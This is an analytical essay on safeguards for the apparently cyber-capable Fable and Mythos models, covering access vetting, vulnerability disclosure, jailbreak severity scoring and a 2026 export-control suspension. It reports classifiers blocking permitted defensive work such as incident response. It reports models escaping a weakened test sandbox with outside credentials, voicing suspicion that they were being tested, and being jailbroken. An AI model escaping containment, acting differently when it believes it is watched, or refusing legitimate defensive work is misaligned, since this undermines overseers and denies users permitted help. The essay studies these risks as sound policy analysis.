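Restricting which systems a model can connect to is a more direct remedy than restricting user requests. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a test. A customer who lets Mythos attack a test system could likewise allow it to connect only to that system.

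Developers can also train the model to stay within such limits, and Anthropic seems to have made progress here. It tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Both 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

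## What withholding costs defenders

Fable's safeguards make a target safer when they block its attacker, but they can also block defenders. A blocked defender may take longer to fix a flaw or contain a break-in, which helps whoever is attacking them. A fair assessment has to weigh this loss of security against whatever the safeguards prevent.

### Complaints about blocked work

Complaints began on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable passed his routine work to the weaker Opus 4.8. The work included incident response (dealing with a break-in after it happens), detection and basic forensics, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026). CSO suggested that the classifiers might be reacting to cybersecurity as a subject instead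 of separating harmless requests from malicious ones.

Lee was one person doing initial testing. But the list of categories Anthropic published in July puts incident response, log analysis and threat hunting under benign use, so these blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's own rules.

Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback is a poor guide to how often defenders encounter one. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that security teams are not a representative sample of users. If 1% of all sessions involved security work and Fable blocked something in every one of them, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The later falls of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks have the same limitation, because they combine programmers who triggered the classifiers by accident with professionals who triggered them all day.

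Anthropic also blocks some defensive work on purpose. Its July list puts bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their products, in the same high-risk category as hacking. In October Anthropic warned unverified users that the classifiers might also interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. The July list counts taking malware apart as benign, so the warning about malware analysis probably means that the classifiers still cannot reliably distinguish analysing malware from writing it.

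Exploit validation means checking whether an attacker could really use a flaw. A team with 300 reported flaws and time to fix 20 this month needs to know which 20 matter, and a working exploit is the most convincing evidence. Without it, the team may spend the month fixing flaws that no attacker could use.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models, not just Anthropic's. How much a defender loses from each block depends on what they get instead. Opus 4.8 can probably read a server log almost as well as Fable, so a defender loses little when a log question is rerouted. A penetration tester loses more, because Opus has its own blocks on high-risk security work.

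### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Project Glasswing's results give some idea of what defenders without access to the restricted model are missing. By 22 May, about six weeks after the project started, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

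Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, saying that publishing details too early would put the software's users at risk. More complete figures exist for a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers. The table combines figures from Anthropic's May update and its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source vulnerabilities, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
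|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported vulnerabilities patched | 6% | 12% |

A mailing-list message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserves the May figures for reports and patches. The November count of candidates includes findings by both Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

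The share of reported vulnerabilities that had been patched doubled in five months, but the backlog still grew. Anthropic reported about 3,500 more vulnerabilities and maintainers patched about 530, so the number reported but not known to be patched rose from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. Maintainers may have fixed some of these without announcing it. On the other hand, a vulnerability counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if nobody has installed it.

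Most candidates haven't reached a maintainer. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. But Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed findings, and it says limited capacity is holding up many confirmed ones. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without independent review, and these may include false alarms.

In June, Schneier on Security objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic has since published more records. When Garrity (2026) examined them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patches but the detailed ledger behind it showed 202.

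Garrity also compared severity ratings. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Outside reviewers had been somewhat more favorable in May, when they confirmed 62% of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Either figure is a reason to treat the headline count of 10,000 severe flaws with caution, though the partners may have checked their findings more carefully than a model does in its first estimate.

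Repairs go much faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also controls the code. Mozilla used Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 and fixed all of them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks earlier in the year. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round with a newer Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The doubling he reported for Mythos 5.2 concerns discovery, so it doesn't show how many of the new findings Mozilla has fixed.

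In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, businesses used Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes the difference to the businesses fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Excluding a company that can fix its own code therefore probably harms security more than excluding a researcher who would add another report to a volunteer's queue.

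### Who can get vetted access

Project Glasswing chose its members by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This was a sensible way to choose the first 50, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a local clinic's booking system. But it leaves out smaller organisations like the clinic, which also have to defend their systems.

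The Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing in October, instead asks applicants to show that they do legitimate security work. Anthropic reviews the applications itself, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026).

A public record of past work seems to help researchers a great deal in getting approved. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom the safeguards blocked one morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. Based on the programme's early members, the newsletter guesses that Anthropic looks for published research, credited vulnerabilities, conference talks or a security firm with customers. Those members are a small sample from before the October expansion, but such a record would be easy to check and fairly hard to fake.

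OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now part of its Daybreak security products. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams from April, and described a shift from limiting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, their security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. Individuals must be at least 18, and approval isn't automatic. An administrator must approve and submit a company's application.

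Approval doesn't necessarily bring full access. Fortune (2026) reported that at Astra's launch, approved Daybreak customers could use the model for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits. Approved customers also can't pass their access on to clients, so a consultancy that protects 50 small firms can use the model but can't build it into a service for them.

Independent researchers can apply to both companies, but Anthropic offers them only its lowest level, which excludes exploit development. That level suits code reviewers but seriously restricts bug-bounty hunters, who often have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will pay for it. If Anthropic does rely on a public record, beginners would need one to get the tool, even though the tool might have helped them build that record faster.

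Small companies can apply for the higher levels if they qualify as organisations, but they have less time for paperwork and fewer published findings to show. Confidentiality has also been an obstacle. In an early version of its application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic told customers with zero data retention that they weren't eligible. It still requires members to allow data retention unless it has granted them an exemption for Fable or Mythos, so a firm whose clients forbid it from leaving their data with a supplier may have to negotiate an exemption first.

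Organisations outside the United States started at a disadvantage. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that the first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic still works with the US government to grant the level of access for testing power grids, so foreign electricity companies may find that access slower or more awkward to obtain.

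In November the Austrian outlet news.at reported in *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* that Mythos 5.2 remained out of reach for private individuals and most companies. Security professionals can apply for access even as individuals, but the report is about right for the much larger number of people who run a server or maintain a small program and have no security credentials. Their access to the best tools now depends partly on decisions by two AI companies, a change that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described at Fable's launch.

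### Scanning without direct access

Claude Security is Anthropic's main way of helping companies outside the verification programme. It lets Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5.2. Once an administrator has turned the product on, a user selects a code repository. Mythos searches it for vulnerabilities and lists each one with its type, severity rating, confidence rating and a suggested fix.

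The user never sends Mythos a prompt. To apply a fix, the user opens Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which runs on whatever models the user's company can already use, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic argued when it introduced this arrangement in August that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Somebody who can only receive a list of flaws and patches is much less able to do so. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products on the same principle.

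The scanner is a good compromise for the task it covers. The remaining risk is that a customer could scan code it doesn't own, such as a popular open-source library, and keep the results. A list of confirmed flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits. But Fable may already search source code for any paying user, so the scanner adds only the flaws that Mythos finds and Fable would miss or refuse to look for.

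Claude Security does not help a team that is responding to a break-in or has to test a product without its source code. It also requires an Enterprise plan, which a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have. For open-source software, Anthropic has instead set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits, part of it for patching. Credits pay for computation, so they will help most where a maintainer has time to review the patches the model writes.

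### Does finding flaws favour the defender?

Anthropic permits some vulnerability finding because it believes defenders gain more from it than attackers do. In its July post, it attributes this view to the security community and adds that the US government has long considered responsible disclosure in the national interest in the great majority of cases.

The argument is that a defender who finds a flaw can fix it once and protect every user who installs the fix, while an attacker who finds it can exploit it only until somebody else finds and fixes it. Defenders also usually have the source code and can search it before they release the software. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, repeated searches should gradually leave fewer to find, and Grinstead's remark about fewer and subtler bugs suggests that this may be happening in Firefox. On this view, keeping a good flaw-finder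 from defenders prolongs the period in which attackers have flaws to find.

The assumption that patches arrive before exploits is weak. A patch shows attackers which lines of code were wrong, so once it is published, they can try to build an exploit before everyone has installed it. The Hacker News reports that Mythos Preview, given only a published vulnerability and its patch, built working exploits for Linux in under a day each, for a few thousand dollars or less of computing.

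If a user installs the patch *I* days after its release and an attacker needs *E* days to build an exploit from it, the user is exposed for

*I* − *E*

days, or not at all if *E* is larger. Take a company that installs patches after two weeks. If an exploit takes ten days of expert work, the company is exposed for four days. If a model can build it in one day, the company is exposed for 13, although it is patching exactly as fast as before. A user whose software updates itself overnight is safe in both cases.

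Unpatched flaws are also a risk, because an attacker may find them independently. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them first. An attacker with a similar model could make the same discoveries and would keep quiet. Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them therefore doesn't automatically make anyone safer. The high- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

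None of this is a good reason to keep flaw-finding from people who can fix their own software. The race between attackers and defenders after a patch is released depends on how quickly attackers can write exploits, and Fable blocks exploit writing. Since version 5.1, Anthropic has allowed searches for flaws in source code while blocking exploits. This gives defenders much of the benefit without helping attackers write exploits faster. It helps less when defenders need exploits for their own tests, and its value will fall as open-weight models, which lag by some months, catch up.

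Excluded defenders may also have better substitutes than Anthropic's figures suggest. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague replicated the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify. It used a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness, the software that directs a model and gives it tools. If that holds for harder tasks, a skilled team would lose fairly little by being excluded. But attackers can build harnesses too, so withholding the model would also do less to hinder them.

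### What would show that withholding does harm

The clearest evidence that withholding hurts defenders would be a real attack through a flaw that an excluded defender could have found and fixed. The attack would count only if the software's maintainers had been refused access to Mythos, the restricted version, or had no realistic way to get it. Mythos would also have to be able to find the flaw when the maintainers' existing tools could not. And the maintainers would need to have had enough time to release a patch, and the victim enough time to install it, before the attack.

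Researchers could look for such cases systematically. The American government publishes a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Researchers could take a year's worth, obtain the code as it stood before each attack, and have Mythos, Fable and the best open-weight model search it. Suppose Mythos finds 150 of 200 such flaws and the best available alternative finds 135 of those 150. Of the 15 flaws that the alternative misses, ten are in software whose maintainers already had Mythos, and two others could not have been patched in time. Withholding would then have contributed to three of the 200 attacks. The models' training data would have to exclude the later patches, or the test would overstate their ability to find flaws.

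Such a test would miss the harm that blocks cause by delaying incident response. An exercise could measure the delay directly. Teams of similar skill would respond to the same staged break-in, some using Fable and some using Mythos, and the organisers would compare how long each team took to find and remove the intruder.

The October expansion of the verification programme also creates a natural experiment. Anthropic could count the vulnerabilities that newly admitted teams fixed in the months before and after they got Mythos, and compare those counts with the counts for similar teams still waiting. If the admitted teams fixed many more, the wait left the other teams with vulnerabilities they could have fixed. If the admitted teams found more but fixed about the same number, the shortage was in people to write and install patches, and earlier access would have helped little.

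## What evidence would justify withholding a capability

Anthropic can withhold a capability by blocking one kind of request, reserving the capability for vetted users, or withdrawing the whole model. The more honest users would lose, the stronger the evidence should be. A classifier can reasonably block a request on suspicion, because the user still gets a fallback answer. Withdrawing a model that people mostly use for unrelated work requires much stronger evidence.

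### Evidence that isn't enough

An output can look forbidden but be harmless, since code labelled as an exploit may not run or may repeat an attack taught in beginners' tutorials. The Amazon researchers' June report included one demonstration of an exploit, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

A single bypass is weak evidence for withholding a capability, because every public model, dangerous or not, probably has one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the American standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Potential victims care about how long an attacker would need to find a bypass, which the proof doesn't settle.

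A high benchmark score is evidence of what a model can do under test conditions. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, points out that performance varies with the tools, time and expertise available, and that safe tests can't fully reproduce real crises. Scores also become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capability may become commonplace defensive practice. A score's significance also depends on the best alternative, so 80% is alarming if that alternative scores 10% but not if it scores 79%.

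### What testers would have to show

To justify withholding a capability, the evidence has to show that the model's output works. Testers can check an exploit by running it against a vulnerable copy of the software and then against a patched copy, where it should fail. Anthropic treats a jailbreak as less serious if only some of its outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. That makes sense for written reports of suspected flaws, which take skill to check, but less sense for exploits, because an attacker can try 50 on his own copy of the software and keep the one that works.

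Withholding a capability also requires evidence that weaker public tools can't produce the same output. Testers should give the other models the same task, information and budget. A weaker model that spots a flaw when shown the faulty function might not find it in a million lines of code. Testers should also leave the other models' safeguards on, or make the attacker in the test get past them, since a real attacker would have to.

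The jailbreak method should carry over to other targets. To test this, one team could settle on a technique and another could then choose new targets for it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also recommends assessing a jailbreak's depth, meaning whether it works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out alone. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 worked for single answers but only partly for long tasks.

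People who aren't experts should be able to use the jailbreak. Anthropic separates the two relevant kinds of expertise, hacking and manipulating language models. A person may know a lot about one and little about the other. Testers could give the written method to programmers who have never jailbroken a model and time how long they take to produce a working attack. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, also stresses whether someone could build the technique into a tool. Later users of such a tool would hardly need any skill with models.

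Finally, the method would have to spread before the developer could fix it. Whether it would depends on how soon other people would find it and how long a fix would take. According to CNAS, AISI found its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. Other skilled teams might therefore have found one soon afterwards, though few have AISI's experience. The fix also has to stop variations on the method, so testers should try new wording against it before anyone considers the problem solved.

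Some cases are urgent even if they fail several of these tests. A working exploit for an unknown flaw in hospital software could do great harm even if the jailbreak that produced it never works again. The first response in such a case should be to warn the software's maker and get the flaw patched, not to withdraw the model.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Its four axes cover most of the same factors. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon a jailbreak could cause real harm.

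| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

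Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 ("Informational"), however easy or widespread it is. Otherwise, Anthropic adds the four scores, and the total determines the band: CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection (typing database commands into a web form) taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

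Anthropic may raise the calculated band if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. It might raise the band if a single output is severe enough to need a response, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak is worse in combination with other known problems.

### Log4Shell at different dates

Log4Shell was a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Anthropic uses it to illustrate its rule on finding vulnerabilities, and it also appears in three of the scale's examples. In each, a jailbroken model finds the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and one in the present. The two December 2021 jailbreaks are rated more severe, and the present-day one is rated CJS-0 because it no longer adds any capability.

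The invented scores below show how this might work and include an additional date, shortly after the flaw became public. In this example, every axis runs from 0 to 4 and the technique finds only this flaw, so breadth is 0.

| Situation | Gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw unknown, jailbreak secret | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Flaw unknown, jailbreak public | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
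| Flaw just published, jailbreak public | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Present day | 0 | – | – | – | Scoring stops |

The third total is higher than the first, which seems wrong. In the first situation, a model can find a previously unknown flaw that affects servers worldwide, while in the third it adds a little help to what anyone can read in the news. Anthropic could correct the first rating by raising its band, since it lists a novel critical flaw in widely used software as one reason for doing so, but that correction would depend on somebody's judgement rather than on the scores.

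### Adding or multiplying

Simply multiplying the four scores would be worse than Anthropic's current method. Breadth is 0 in every row of the table, so every product would be 0, even for an undiscovered vulnerability like Log4Shell. The argument for multiplying is that a jailbreak with a tiny gain shouldn't become serious just because it is popular.

Adding points is more defensible than it looks, because the bands are meant to be exponential. If each point on an axis triples the risk, adding points is the same as multiplying risks, so a total of 6 means 3^6, or 729, units of risk and a total of 7 means 2,187. The weakness is that adding assumes a point is worth the same on every axis. If a point of capability gain instead multiplied the risk by ten, while the other points still tripled it, the secret jailbreak in the first row would come to 90,000 units and the public one in the third row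 to 7,290, which is a more sensible order.

An older scale leaves out gain entirely. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores jailbreaks out of ten based on how many models and vendors they affect, how flexibly they work across subjects, and how dangerous the outputs are. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives danger only 30% of the weight, so a jailbreak that works everywhere but produces nothing dangerous could score 7 out of 10.

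### Who chooses the comparison

Scoring stops if a jailbreak gives attackers no gain over existing tools, so whoever decides what counts as an existing tool has a lot of power over the result. For the Amazon report, Anthropic chose the eight comparison models and ran the tests itself. Before it published the scale, it had also concluded that the reported jailbreaks gave attackers "no Mythos-specific uplift".

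Anthropic may well have been right about that. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the Amazon jailbreak as minor at most, though it noted that outsiders knew little about it. The axes look reasonable too, since CNAS had independently proposed a similar set a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. But a developer has an interest in a low score for its own model. The rule against lowering a rating doesn't remove that problem, because the developer still decides the four scores, including the zero that ends the assessment.

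CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. This would be slower than letting the developer decide, but the government would no longer have to rely on the developer's assessment.

Even an independent scorer would have to deal with a moving baseline. If one company's public model starts finding slightly harder flaws, a rival can let its own model find them too, which would count as no added help to attackers, and then go slightly further. Each step looks harmless compared with the last, but after a year every public model might be much more useful to attackers. Scorers could guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date.

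The baseline has moved a long way since July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Anthropic has tested GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can now download. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench runs, compared with 56 for Mythos, apparently the Preview version. In an internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion in September.

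A jailbreak that unlocked only Preview's level of exploit writing would therefore now score low on capability gain, though one that unlocked everything Mythos 5.2 can do might still score high. GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power, so it is a realistic alternative for a well-funded gang but perhaps not for someone with only a laptop.

### Lessons from software vulnerabilities

Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, but the two measure different things. CVSS describes the flaw, not what a new tool adds, so Log4Shell keeps its score of 10 even though every scanner can now find it.

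Resilient Cyber warns against repeating many organisations' mistake of letting the CVSS score alone decide which flaws to fix first. The score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The American government has since stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and organisations that use it can cover the same risk with about an eighth of the work.

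Anthropic's scale has a similar gap, since none of its axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use in its response plans. For example, if attackers were using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

Software makers also have settled customs for reporting flaws privately and publishing them after a repair. *From bugs to bypasses*, a paper by the UK's AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, examines how far these customs could work for AI. A company that hosts its model can update a classifier for every user at once, while a software patch helps only those who install it. But a retrained classifier may still miss the same trick in different words, whereas a patch usually removes a particular flaw for good.

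### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework is therefore still controlled by AI developers, though no longer by a single company.

The Forum grades jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak gets the top grade for capability gain if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. It gets the top grade for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign.

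Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum for the rest of the rating. This presumably prevents a popular but nearly useless jailbreak from being rated as severe, which would fix the problem in the Log4Shell table. The developer should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, but under its ordinary policies.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so the framework can't yet settle a dispute between a developer and a government.

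### A simple decision rule

A severity rating can't determine whether to withhold a capability, because it leaves out what defenders would lose. A rough calculation can include both sides:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *e* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of attackers who try to use the model, *p* is the chance that each gets through, *e* is the number of extra successful attacks that each attacker who gets through can carry out, and *L* is the average loss per attack. Extra attacks include those an attacker knew how to carry out without the model but wouldn't have had time for. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls this increase in scale and speed "throughput uplift". The developer should then compare the expected harm with the losses that defenders avert by using the model.

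The table applies the rule to one year, with invented numbers. Open release means no safeguards. Safeguarded release means a public version with safeguards and a restricted version for vetted users, as with Fable and Mythos. Each attacker who gets through carries out half an extra attack on average, and each attack costs $1 million.

| Policy | Attackers who try | Chance of getting through | Expected harm | Losses averted | Net benefit |
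|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 2,000 | 100% | $1,000m | $600m | −$400m |
| Safeguarded release | 2,000 | 5% | $52m | $400m | $348m |
| Vetted access only | 200 | 2% | $2m | $250m | $248m |

The harm from safeguarded release includes $50 million through the public version and, as in the last row, $2 million through vetted accounts. Adding a public version to vetted access causes $50 million more harm but prevents another $150 million, so it is worth doing. It would stop being worthwhile if more than 15% of attackers got through, the average loss rose above $3 million, or mistaken blocks cut the extra benefit to defenders below $50 million.

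Changing one input at a time can put any of the three policies first:

| Change | Open release | Safeguarded release | Vetted access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of attackers get past the public safeguards | −$400m | −$102m | **$248m** |
| Average loss rises to $5 million | −$4,400m | $140m | **$240m** |
| Extra attacks fall from 0.5 to 0.05 | **$500m** | $395m | $250m |

In the last row, attackers can already get nearly the same help from a downloaded model. The row assumes that defenders gain as much as before, which may be too generous, because they can download the model too. If their benefit also fell to a tenth, safeguarded release would again rank first, but the choice would matter much less. A better open-weight model is therefore a reason to loosen safeguards only if it reduces attackers' gains by more than it reduces defenders' gains.

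Repair speed affects *p*. Suppose 5% of attackers normally get past the public safeguards, but 90% do while a published jailbreak works. If attackers are spread evenly over the year, the average for the year stays below 15% as long as such jailbreaks work for no more than about six weeks in total. In practice, attackers would rush to use a published jailbreak, so the developer would have less time than that.

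Averages can also obscure a small group of attackers who cause most of the harm. The 2,000 attackers might be 1,900 beginners, with a 1% chance of getting through and losses of $500,000 per attack, and 100 professionals, with an 80% chance and losses of $10 million per attack. The average chance is still about 5% and the average loss per attacker about $1 million, but the expected harm through the public version rises from $50 million to about $405 million. It would then be better to give only vetted users access to the capability.

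That result depends on professionals gaining as much from the model as beginners do. If professionals already have good tools and gain only 0.1 extra attacks each, the harm falls to about $85 million and the public version is once again worth releasing. On these numbers, Anthropic's decision to reserve the top score for jailbreaks that help experts is sensible, because experts do most of the damage. The decision would be a mistake if a jailbreak mainly turned very large numbers of beginners into competent attackers.

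Rare disasters can also change the answer. If one attack in 1,000 caused a loss of $5 billion, for example by shutting down a power grid, it would add $5 million to the average loss. An estimate based only on ordinary ransomware cases would leave this out.

Testers can measure *p* and *e* far better than anyone can estimate the number of attackers or the size of the losses. They can measure *p* by giving people of different skill levels a fixed time to get past the safeguards, and *e* by giving similar people either the unlocked model or the best alternative and counting their successful attacks. A developer should do this separately for each kind of request, since the results for searching source code could easily be the opposite of those for writing exploits. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes refusal policies based on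 a request's content, which each organisation can tune to its own view of the risks.

When the numbers are too uncertain to rank the policies, it matters whether the developer can reverse its decision. Publishing a model's weights is so hard to undo that a developer should have stronger evidence of safety before doing so than before releasing a hosted model.

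## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department acted as if the separation between Fable and Mythos had failed. It put export controls on both models three days after their launch, and Anthropic took them offline for every customer. The department withdrew the controls 18 days later. It has never published a detailed reason for either decision.

| Date (2026) | Event |
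|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials about a way past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
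| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### From a phone call to a suspension

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. In the days after the launch, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5, found the bypass and reported it to Anthropic. It is unclear whether the White House had asked for the tests, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

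Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

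Sources gave conflicting accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without further details. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by about 10 p.m. Axios also quoted a source close to Anthropic as saying the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

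### Why a rule about foreign nationals shut off everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The directive didn't ban either model, so American citizens could in principle have gone on using both.

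Under the "deemed export" rule in American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even within the United States. A Canadian programmer in Chicago therefore needed a licence just as one in Toronto did. A company can usually tell roughly where a customer is connecting from, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check citizenship. Because the directive took effect immediately, the company cut off all its customers. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

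The 26 June exemption avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick attached a list of organisations that no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. The exemption covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This approach could hardly have worked for Fable, because its customers include anyone with a paid account.

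For the next four days, no customer could use the model with more safeguards, though some organisations could use the one with fewer. The government was evidently more willing to rely on vetting than on classifiers. That preference is reasonable if the concern is that a clever prompt could get past the safeguards, since a prompt can't defeat an identity check. But the government may also just have found it easier to list approved organisations.

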